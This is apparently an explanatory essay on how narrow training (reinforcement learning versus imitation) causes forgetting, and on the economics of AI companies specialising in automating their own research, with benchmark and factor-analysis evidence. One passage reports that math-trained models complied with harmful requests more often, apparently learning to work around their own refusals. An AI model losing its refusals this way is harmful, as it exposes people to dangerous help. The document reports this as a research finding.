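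Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much models forget when trained with reinforcement learning and with imitation. To keep unequal settings from skewing the comparison, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning a new task and keeping earlier skills. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. At the same level of skill on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier skills, while imitation caused much more forgetting, especially in mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses elsewhere.

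### Measuring how far a model has moved

Shenfeld and colleagues explain this difference by how far training moves the model's outputs from the original's. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If *P*(*y*) is the probability that the original model gives answer *y* and *Q*(*y*) is the probability after training, then

KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*y*) × ln(*P*(*y*)/*Q*(*y*)),

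where the sum runs over all possible answers. The result is 0 if nothing has changed, and it becomes large when the trained model rarely gives answers that the original often gave.

Suppose a programming task has two correct solutions, one with a loop and one with recursion, and the original model writes the loop 80% of the time. A developer trains the model to imitate examples that mostly use recursion, so it now writes the loop 10% of the time. The divergence is

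0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) = 1.66 − 0.30 = 1.36.

Reinforcement learning rewards both solutions equally, so it gives the model no reason to change its preference. If chance moved the loop's share to 70% anyway, the divergence would be

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) = 0.107 − 0.081 = 0.026.

Both trained models always solve the task, but the imitating model has moved much further from the original model. The "razor" in the paper's title refers to reinforcement learning's tendency to find a good solution close to the original model.

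Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea on a small network that recognised handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further to decide whether a digit was odd or even, accepting any even digit as a correct answer for an even one, and then checked how well it still recognised clothing. The KL divergence, measured only on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the parameter change explained 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

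The researchers also worked out which correct labels would change the network least. A network trained to imitate those labels forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. Imitation therefore isn't harmful in itself, as long as the examples are close to what the model would have done anyway.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also concludes that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting mainly because the model trains on its own outputs. Imitation also caused less forgetting when the model wrote new examples at the start of each pass through the data, though writing them takes extra computing power. Reinforcement learning may also be slower. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model used by Shenfeld and colleagues learned science questions faster through imitation than through reinforcement learning, but that imitation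 disrupted more of the model's internal circuits.

Later tests of KL divergence have given less clear results. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that on one dataset, more divergence came with more forgetting, but on another it often came with less forgetting of how to follow instructions. Each comparison had only six data points, so the evidence is weak either way. A more basic problem is that Shenfeld and colleagues measure divergence on the new task. A model could change little when it writes code but a lot when it answers legal questions, so divergence on code predicts damage to legal skills well only if the two tend to change together.

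### Longer training

Some of the damage from imitation may be temporary. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, reproduced Huan and colleagues' result by training the same Qwen model for one pass through about 20,000 worked solutions in mathematics. They then trained it for eight passes, or 640 steps, and tested it along the way:

| Test | Before | After 20 steps | After 640 steps |
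|---|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions | 64.2 | 35.6 | 68.4 |
| Coding | 37.5 | 15.5 | 54.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 41.8 | 29.3 | 63.4 |
| Broad knowledge | 61.8 | 40.8 | 74.2 |

Answer length helps explain the dip. On the instruction test, the average answer grew from 3,700 tokens to 28,300, close to the limit, and later shrank to 3,800. At first the model had learned to think at length but not to reach an answer.

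Short training may not fully explain the damage that Huan and colleagues found. Their model, trained to imitate about 70,000 solutions, counting repeats, scored 42.3 on following instructions. Ren and colleagues' model had already recovered to 61.7 after about 41,000. The data and training schedule also differed, so it is hard to say what caused the gap.

Not every model recovered fully. IBM's Granite model improved greatly at mathematics and science, but its score for following instructions fell from 55.2 to 26.5 in the first 20 steps and recovered only to 42.3 by the end. The smallest Qwen model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse on every test. The models that the researchers checked for safety also complied with harmful requests more often, a kind of damage that a test of law or medicine would not detect. Apparently, they had learned to keep looking for a way around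 any obstacle, including their own tendency to refuse.

Ren and colleagues also compared imitation with reinforcement learning, using the same starting model, problems and number of updates. Imitation did better on all five reasoning tests, but the results for other skills were mixed. This weakens the simple rule that imitation damages a model and reinforcement learning doesn't. It doesn't show that imitation is better in general, because the two methods used different amounts of computing power.

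Long reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model that handles images and text on five subjects in turn: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. Its average score on 11 outside tests fell from 59.5 to 44.9 with imitation, and to between 50.9 and 53.1 with three standard forms of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did less damage than imitation, but a loss of 6 to 9 points is still substantial. An AI company that trained a model on one kind of research task after another could see similar forgetting.

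A model can even forget what it is practising. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's success rate on each test problem while it trained on mathematics, in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's best rate on each problem was on average 28.2 points above its starting rate, but by the end of training it had lost 17.5 of those points, leaving a gain of 10.7. This forgetting can become permanent, because a model learns nothing from a problem once all its attempts fail. The study tested only the kinds of problem the model practised, but it would be surprising if unrewarded skills were less prone to forgetting than rewarded ones.

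### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to mix broad data into the specialist training, which comes close to minimising errors on general and specialist skills together. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this with Nemotron 3 Super, an NVIDIA model whose training data is public. The developers added some of the original data and new answers that the unmodified model had written to general questions. An AI company already has its own broad data, but training on it takes extra computing power. If a fifth of the training uses broad data, keeping the same amount of research practice requires 25% more training. The company also has to choose which skills to protect.

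Shen and colleagues tested a narrower version of this remedy, in which the model keeps training on its own earlier successes. The 8-billion-parameter model's best rates were 22.1 points above the start, compared with 28.2 without the remedy, but they then fell by only 4.5 points. Its final gain was 17.6 points, compared with 10.7 without the remedy. This method protects earlier mathematical skills during further mathematics training, but it can't protect legal skills unless the stored successes include legal work.

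A developer can also penalise drift. The training then maximises

reward − β × KL divergence from the original model,

where a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. The penalty doesn't distinguish between harmful and useful changes, so it can slow learning. The usual version also measures drift only on the new task. Luo and colleagues found that it consistently reduced learning without reliably reducing forgetting. They proved that the loss on an old task is limited by the divergence on that same task, but a developer who no longer has the old data can't measure this.

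The alternative method finds the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks and penalises further movement in them. With this method, the model's average on the 11 outside tests rose to 64.3, higher than before any training. But the method protects nothing during the first task, because there are no earlier parameter movements to measure, so a company that treated AI research as one huge task would get no benefit from it.

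Another approach is to train separate specialists and combine them. NVIDIA did this by using its teachers to train one main model. Averaging the specialists' parameters takes less compute, but it requires them to have started from the same model, and it can weaken both skills. In the two-parameter example, the coding specialist ended at *w* = 2 and *v* = 1, while the original law model had *w* = 1 and *v* = 0. Their average has a coding error of 1 and a law error of 0.25, so it is worse at each subject than the specialist in that subject. Both methods require training every specialist, and a company that trains only a research specialist can combine it only with the original model.

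The last remedy leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the addition to each large table of parameters is the product of two thin tables. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million parameters, while two thin tables of 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096 have about 131,000 together, or 0.8% as many. Removing the added parameters restores the original model exactly, so a company could switch them on for research and off for everything else. While switched on, they affect every answer and can still damage other skills. They may also be too few to hold everything a model would learn from very long research training.

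### What the experiments can show about frontier models

These experiments make it unlikely that narrow training always ruins a model's other skills, since several models improved on almost every test after training on mathematics alone. They also show that serious damage is possible, even with reinforcement learning. They are less useful for predicting the amount of damage to a leading company's model, because the models tested have at most 32 billion parameters, and Shenfeld and colleagues say it is unknown whether their KL result holds for frontier models.

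Larger models seem more robust to narrow training. Huan and colleagues tested two families of imitating models at both 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and the larger model did better on the index in both families. Ren and colleagues also found that larger Qwen models gained more outside mathematics. A leading developer can also add broad data, which most of these experiments deliberately left out. But its reinforcement learning would last far longer, and results from Luo, Shen and their colleagues suggest that forgetting can build up over time.

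The choice of tests also limits what researchers can find. According to *CapTrack* (2026), most studies of forgetting cover only a small part of what matters when people use a model. Damage can vary a lot between subjects. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate solutions to mathematics problems. Its score fell by 12% in engineering and 3.7% in law, but only 0.1% in business, so a test of business alone would have shown almost no damage. A combined task can be a better test because it needs the old and new skills at once. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), training raised a model's accuracy in mathematics from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following instructions about the format of its answers.

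Most of these studies compare a model before and after narrow training, so they measure whether other skills got worse, not how much those skills would have improved with broader training. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning raised the instruction-following score from 69.2 to 70.0, which rules out damage on that test. The comparison doesn't show how high the score would have been if part of the training had covered instruction following.

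Ren and colleagues ran one experiment that comes close to measuring opportunity cost. They trained another copy of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 coding solutions, with the same schedule as the mathematics copy. Training on mathematics raised the coding score from 37.5 to 54.5, and training on coding raised it to 66.9. So for the copy trained on mathematics,

opportunity cost in coding = (66.9 − 37.5) − (54.5 − 37.5) = 29.4 − 17.0 = 12.4 points.

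A test for damage would have shown a 17-point gain and no damage. In the other direction, the coding copy scored 60.3 on a mathematics competition, 5.7 points below the mathematics copy. The two sets of solutions came from different sources, so differences in quality may explain part of these gaps. Transfer made up for more than half of the missing practice in coding because mathematics and coding are unusually close. It would probably make up for less in law, where a model also needs facts that neither subject teaches.

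## What developers gain from training narrowly or broadly

A developer that concentrates training on AI research gives up skills its model could have gained at other work, even if the training doesn't damage the skills it already has. The developer may accept that loss because it can use a better research model to build its next model, which would speed up later progress. Broader training would instead give it a more widely skilled model now, along with revenue from customers such as law firms.

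### The case for starting with AI research

The AI researcher Daniel Paleka argues in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) that every company serious about winning the AI race is focused on automating its own research. He sees little point yet in automating anything else, except to earn money or to attract investors and staff. He thinks other skills can wait until further work on automating research no longer speeds it up much.

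His reason is that the gains compound. If AI doubles the productivity of an AI company's research, the company finds the next improvement in AI sooner, and that improvement can speed up its research again. Doubling a law firm's productivity lets the firm handle more cases, but the next improvement in AI comes hardly any sooner. Paleka adds that an AI company is well placed to speed up its own research because it knows what slows its researchers down, can record their work and train models to imitate it, and can move computing power to wherever the delay is worst.

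Anthropic describes the same loop to investors. In a November 2026 video, transcribed by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown explains what the company calls compute multipliers, discoveries that let it train an equally good model with less computing power. A multiplier of 4 cuts the computing power needed to a quarter, and multipliers combine, so two discoveries with a multiplier of 2 would together have the same effect. As an example of AI's contribution, Brown says Mythos got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days, when supporting a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers months. The video is a sales pitch, but it shows how research skill could support breadth, since more efficient training leaves more computing power for every subject, including law.

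Paleka expects the automation of AI research to advance fairly steadily, because companies work on it constantly and have probably already made the easy gains. Slow progress in teaching or fiction may only mean that few people have tried. When companies turn to such work, teachers and novelists could see AI improve much more abruptly than researchers did. Before that, he expects a year or two in which public models perform far below their potential at work unrelated to AI research, because the best staff are busy elsewhere.

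Paleka also thinks models no longer improve at everything together. From 2019 to 2023, developers trained ever larger models on internet text, and the models improved at all kinds of skills without anyone targeting them. Since then, developers have again relied on carefully chosen data and environments. Paleka expects reinforcement learning to generalise somewhat further at some point, but he doubts that such broad improvement will happen again, because the remaining skills have less in common.

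That last point makes his forecast harder to defend. If the remaining skills have little in common, someone has to work on each separately, and an abrupt catch-up requires automated researchers to do this in many fields at once. They could write the training code quickly, but if Reed is right that most of the missing data comes from real work with real customers, they would still have to wait for it.

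### The case for ordinary work

Erdil and Barnett, who wrote for Epoch AI that full research automation needs broad skills, also make an economic argument for breadth. They estimate that research and development accounts for only about 20% of the growth in US labour productivity (output per hour of work) since 1988. Labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year, of which 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the growth that remains after economists account for the amount of labour and capital.

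The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.2 points to privately funded research. For public research, Erdil and Barnett rely on a 2023 study by Fieldhouse and Mertens, which attributes a quarter of total factor productivity growth to it. A quarter of 0.8 is another 0.2 points, so

research share = (0.2 + 0.2) / 1.9 = 0.21, or about 20%.

About half of the growth came from giving workers more and better equipment. Much of the rest came from better management, learning by doing and the spread of existing knowledge.

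Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI companies will earn more by automating ordinary office work than by building highly capable assistants for scientists. The US invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private research, and it pays about 20 times as much for labour in general as for research labour. Erdil and Barnett estimate that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, roughly five times the effect of 1% more research. They add that a company keeps only part of the benefit of its research, because other companies learn from it.

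One objection is that these figures understate the value of research, since its benefits spread widely and are hard to trace. Erdil and Barnett reply with an estimate based on work by Bloom and colleagues, who assume that research causes all growth in total factor productivity. Even under that assumption, 1% more research spending raises output by about 0.3%, half the effect of 1% more labour.

But this compares totals, and a developer with few AI workers to deploy cares more about what each one adds. Suppose 1% more research has a fifth of the effect of 1% more labour and costs a twentieth as much. A dollar spent on research then has four times the effect of a dollar spent on labour. The real advantage would be smaller because research also needs equipment, but the example shows that a small sector can still be the best place for the first AI workers. Erdil and Barnett's argument becomes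 stronger once AI labour is cheap enough to use everywhere.

Critics have given other reasons to expect AI research to be automated early. The first AI workers may be expensive to run, so companies would use them in the highest-paid jobs, such as AI research. Failures matter less in research than in surgery, because one good idea can make up for many bad ones. Few regulations require humans to do research. Governments may also care more about AI, chips and weapons than about total economic output.

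The growth figures also cover all research, including drug trials and car design, so they are a poor measure of what AI research is worth to an AI company. Such a company can use a discovery in its own models before competitors learn of it, so it keeps more of the benefit than the average firm does. Even if Erdil and Barnett are right that most of AI's revenue will come from ordinary work, research could still be the fastest route to that revenue, as Paleka argues.

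### When temporary specialisation pays

A simple illustration with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. A developer has 12 months. If it trains broadly throughout, it makes one unit of general progress a month and ends with 12. If it spends the first four months only on research ability, it has eight months left for broad training. Suppose progress in those months is *s* times as fast. Specialising first pays if

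8 × *s* > 12, so *s* must be greater than 12/8, or 1.5.

At twice the original speed, the developer ends with 16 units instead of 12, so its final model is more general because it specialised for a while. But it gains no units in the first four months and catches up with a broadly training rival only in month eight. The speed needed to break even falls to 24/20, or 1.2 times the original, over 24 months, and rises to 6/2, or 3 times, over six months. A company that has to impress customers soon therefore has much less reason to specialise.

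The developer also has to stop in time. Suppose each month of research training adds a quarter of the original speed:

| Months on research only | Months left | Speed afterwards | General progress after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 1.0 | 12 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.0 | 16 |
| 6 | 6 | 2.5 | 15 |
| 8 | 4 | 3.0 | 12 |

Four months is best here, and eight months is no better than none. With 24 months available, ten would be best. A company that plans far ahead might therefore neglect other work for most of a year while still aiming for a general model.

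Research training may directly improve or damage other skills, and this transfer changes the required speed. If each of the four months also brings a quarter of a unit of general progress, the required speed falls from 1.5 to 11/8, or about 1.4. If each month instead does a quarter of a unit of damage, it rises to 13/8, or about 1.6. Both changes are fairly small.

A bigger problem arises if research skill does little to speed up training in other fields. Suppose automated researchers make half of that work four times as fast, but the other half consists of collecting records from law firms and hospitals and takes as long as before. By Amdahl's law, overall progress is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/4), or 1.6 times as fast, and specialising is barely worthwhile. If they can speed up only 40% of the work, overall progress is 1.43 times as fast, and the developer ends with 11.4 units, fewer than if it had never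 specialised. If they can speed up less than a third, specialising leaves the developer worse off however fast they do their part. Reed's argument about missing data implies that the share they can speed up is small for most occupations.

A shortage of computing power has a similar effect. Erdil and Barnett note that in AI, software efficiency and the computing power used for experiments have both grown three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that research depends heavily on experiments. If it does, a company that adds AI researchers without adding chips will soon have more ideas than it can test.

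Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. Below 1, a shortage of one input eventually limits output, however much there is of the other. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. If the same figure held for research effort *L* and computing power *K*, and the two started out equally important, a standard formula would give

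research speed = (½*L*ʳ + ½*K*ʳ)^(1/*r*), with *r* = 1 − 1/0.7 = −0.43.

Both inputs start at 1. If *K* stays at 1 while *L* grows without limit, the first term approaches zero and the speed approaches 2^2.33, so research on the same chips could never become more than about five times as fast. Erdil and Barnett use the 0.7 figure to argue that software improvements alone would not cause an intelligence explosion, though they admit that nobody has a good estimate for AI research. But specialisation can be worthwhile for a company without an explosion. In the example, the company needs a speedup by a factor of 1.5, so even research that levels off at three times its old speed could be enough, as long as data and chips don't delay the broad training that follows.

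Revenue also pays for chips. A developer that specialised might reach a speed of 1.7 but lose so many customers that it could afford less computing power. If that cut its speed by a fifth, to 1.36, it would end up behind. Paleka's exception for work that earns money is therefore a large one, since a company may have to sell work such as spreadsheets and legal drafts to fund its research.

### What OpenAI measures and sells

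OpenAI has published more than most companies about its progress on research automation. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

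Research was not necessarily going four times as fast. Planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and they needed at least one human intervention on more than half of the completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also expects progress to be slower than such figures suggest, partly because of limits on computing power. Nobody can tell from these numbers whether the company has passed a threshold like 1.5.

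Its models' research skill is easier to follow. With OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), released in July, the company introduced an RSI Index that combines several tests of AI research work. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models in the family, scored 57.9%, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5:

| Test | GPT-5.5 (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in OpenAI's research experiments | 50.0 | 68.3 |
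| Writing kernels for OpenAI's own hardware | 29.3 | 61.1 |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 2.65 | 9.69 |
| Improving an existing model in five hours | 38.8 | 50.3 |
| RSI Index | 41.7 | 57.9 |

The four tests average 30.2% for GPT-5.5 and 47.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the index is not a simple average of them. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese introduction to recursive self-improvement, notes that OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks, the weights or the formula. The 57.9% is therefore neither a pass rate nor a measure of how close OpenAI is to recursive self-improvement.

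The separate tests are easier to interpret. In the third, the model gets one H100 and tries to reduce the time a training run needs to reach a set level of accuracy. The score is

(original time − new time) / original time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cut the time by about 10%, while the best human solution cuts it by 72%. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra cut it by 14.5%, so the skills in the index don't all improve together, even within one family of models.

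OpenAI used the same tests for its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and added a set of machine-learning competitions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports each test's results separately, without a combined index. The model scored 78.05% on debugging, or 32 of the 41 bugs, compared with 28 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's researchers had needed hours or days to fix each of these bugs. The score was still below OpenAI's guideline for "High" self-improvement capability, a level in the framework it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs.

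According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), no GPT-5.6 model had reached the High tier for AI self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra reached it in November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), but the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did not. OpenAI's launch page, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gives both models the slogan "A new standard for professional work" and does not present Astra, the more capable model, as a research specialist.

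### From coding models to one main model

OpenAI has made separate coding models in the past. Its first Codex, in 2021, was a version of GPT-3 trained further on public code. In September 2025 it released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained further for programming. By July 2026, however, OpenAI was calling GPT-5.6 Sol its best coding model yet, and it was also the company's flagship for office work and science. Codex is now the name of a product that customers use to write software with these general models.

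If strong coding skill had required a serious loss of ability elsewhere, OpenAI would have had a reason to keep its coding and general models separate. The merger suggests that any loss was small enough to accept, at least for a large model. There may still have been some loss, because merging had other benefits. One model is simpler to maintain and sell, and programmers often need help with documents and planning.

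The Information reports that OpenAI has focused so heavily on coding partly because it hopes to automate researchers' work. Coding also brings in revenue, so training models to code fits both Paleka's strategy and Erdil and Barnett's. Nobody can tell which strategy a company is following just from how much it trains its models to code.

Training for other occupations is better evidence of a broad strategy. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits the model's progress in office work partly to "targeted training for professional environments". Data companies also commission merger paperwork from lawyers, which suggests that AI developers are paying for training in ordinary occupations.

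This fits poorly with Paleka's forecast if it means that AI companies will leave most other work until later. It is compatible with a weaker reading, since he allows for work that brings in money, and businesses pay well for legal and financial help. Teaching and fiction would test the forecast better because they are further from AI research and less profitable.

Outsiders don't know how the leading companies divide their training. The GPT-6 Astra system card describes the training data only as "diverse datasets" and does not give the share of code, law or medicine, the number of environments for each occupation, or the computing power used for each. In its September account of research automation, OpenAI breaks down how its researchers use agents, from writing code to monitoring training runs, but not how it trains the models behind them. NVIDIA describes Nemotron 3 Ultra in far more detail.

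Even a full breakdown of reinforcement learning by subject would not show the opportunity cost. A company might do little of this training on law because it cares little about law, or because the model learns the available legal tasks quickly.

Training for AI research probably displaces other work OpenAI wants, judging by the little the company has revealed about how it reallocates computing power. In August 2026, it restricted work on Astra after early signs that the model had dangerous hacking skills. In the following week, the computing power assigned to reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. OpenAI concludes that computing power remains valuable and that researchers will find other uses for it.

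### Anthropic's limits on Fable 5

A company can also make a released model worse at AI research than the version it uses itself. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced limits on requests about developing frontier language models, such as requests about pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. Willison quotes the company's explanation that recent models can speed up their own development and that it did not want to help the developers most willing to break its terms of service.

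Anthropic planned not to tell users when it applied these limits to AI development requests, though it did tell them when it intervened in risky requests about biology or hacking. It would weaken the answers by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or adding a small set of trained parameters, as in LoRA. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, and to leave nearly all ordinary coding unaffected.

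Researchers objected strongly. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would widen its lead without slowing progress. Willison reports that Anthropic then retreated from the policy. But seven weeks later, Buntz (2026) wrote in *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* that a team of academic and government researchers could not fully test Fable 5 because of deliberate limits on such work. Anthropic may have given up the secrecy but kept some of the restrictions, which would explain both reports.

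That team gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 six days to answer research questions from two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors rejected both results. The agents could read the literature and run hundreds of experiments, but they were poor at deciding which ideas deserved more work. It is unknown whether Fable 5 without its restrictions would have done better. Those restrictions make the public version look less specialised in AI research than the model Anthropic trained, so anyone who compares released models' research scores with their scores in other fields may underestimate the gap.

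## What released models can do outside AI research

If the industry's focus on AI research is making models narrow, the gap between their skill at research and their skill at other work should be growing. Comparing many models across many tests can show whether the models that improve at one kind of work also improve at the rest, which a single low score in law can't.

### Whether skills rise together

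Psychologists have long asked the same question about people. Those who do well on one mental test usually do well on others, and Charles Spearman proposed a common factor, *g*, to account for this. In its simplest form,

score on a test = *w* × *g* + a part specific to that test,

where *g* is one number for each person (or each AI model) and *w* is the weight of the test.

Principal component analysis is a standard way to find the weights. It puts all the tests on the same scale, adds up each model's scores with some weight on each test, and looks for the weights that spread the models' totals out as much as possible. These totals are the first component. The method then looks for another set of weights that captures as much as possible of the variation that is left, and so on. If every pair of *k* tests has the same positive correlation *r*, the first component accounts for

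(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

of all the variation. With ten tests and a correlation of 0.7, that is 73%. With no correlation it is 10%, so the component describes no more than a single test would.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applied this method to benchmarks created since 2023. The first component captured about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, including 0.30 for a test of graduate-level science, 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified, and 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Models that did well on one of these tests therefore tended to do well on the others.

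This pattern allows Epoch AI to publish a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Most models have taken only some of its 41 benchmarks, so Epoch AI works out how hard each benchmark is from the models that have taken several. In simplified form,

predicted score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* controls how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

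Epoch AI also found a weaker component, unrelated to general capability, that separated agentic skill from other skills:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office tasks in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
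| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |

Epoch AI named this component "Claudiness" because the five models that ranked highest on it were all versions of Claude and the five lowest all came from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

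This looks like a faint trace of specialisation. The component was barely larger than the ones Epoch AI found in random data of the same shape. It also doesn't isolate AI research, because its heaviest weights are on office tasks and computer use. The Claude models that Anthropic made into good coding agents were also relatively good at other work that takes many steps and tools, but relatively weak at video and the hardest mathematics.

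Other researchers have counted the factors differently. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023, in which Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and Ilić found a single general factor. Part of the problem is that factor analysis needs tests that cover most of the relevant abilities. Without a test of negotiation, for example, it can't find a negotiation factor. Psychologists took decades to assemble such tests for people, and AI may need different ones.

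The word "general" can also mislead here. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied principal component analysis to 39 models and 14 benchmarks. He points out that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. Models could therefore show a strong common factor even if they can't do most jobs, as long as the things they can do improve together.

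### Why a common factor may not mean transfer

Models that do well in one subject tend to do well in others. Epoch AI calculated the correlation between models' rankings on pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so a model's rank on one benchmark is almost as useful for predicting its rank in a different subject as in the same one.

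Some of this agreement arises because models improve over time. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Suppose two unrelated skills both improve every year. If the yearly trend contributes a variance of 9 to each score and differences between models of the same year contribute 1, the correlation is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9, even though the two skills are uncorrelated among models of the same year.

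The remaining agreement could have two causes. Epoch AI imagines a "deep" world, in which a single underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, and a "contingent" world, in which developers have to work on each ability separately and do so because customers want all of them. These invented scores for a company that trains its models on both coding and law for three years, then on coding alone, show why the two are hard to tell apart:

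| Year | Training | Coding score | Law score in the deep world | Law score in the contingent world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | Both | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 3 | Both | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 4 | Coding only | 85 | 85 | 70 |

For three years the records are identical in both worlds, and a factor analysis would find a perfect common factor in each. The records would differ only in the fourth year. Leading companies have kept training their models on many subjects, so the public record has no equivalent of that year. The training experiments suggest that reality lies between the two worlds, because practice in mathematics improved a Qwen model's coding more than half as much as direct practice in coding would have.

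Epoch AI considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world, and companies' spending on specialised training data somewhat better evidence. It suggests testing models on a task so unusual that no developer has trained for it. If scores on that test still followed the general factor, one underlying ability would be a more likely explanation. But outsiders don't know what models were trained on, and benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention, which would distort the choice of tests.

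In 2026, the difference between the companies was still visible. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, calculated separate indexes for the two fields:

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not given | 167 |

Astra scored only four points higher overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, so a six-point gap between Astra's scores in two fields is not trivial. But gaps this small can be partly noise. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and warn that such scores contain substantial measurement noise. AI research also needs both mathematics and software engineering, so the unevenness doesn't show AI research moving ahead of everything else.

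### Faster progress on well-specified tasks

The best evidence on the speed of recent progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. From August to October 2026, its staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, where they held about 15 interviews and examined data on unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

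The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimated that scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

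METR's rough guess is that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace of progress doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

These findings bear on breadth because an automated researcher is supposed to supply missing skills later, and AI already seems to be speeding up the development of better models. But the index measures tasks with clear answers, and METR considers the link to wider real-world skill uncertain. Models' ability to run a department or handle a long lawsuit could have improved at twice the old rate, at the old rate, or somewhere in between.

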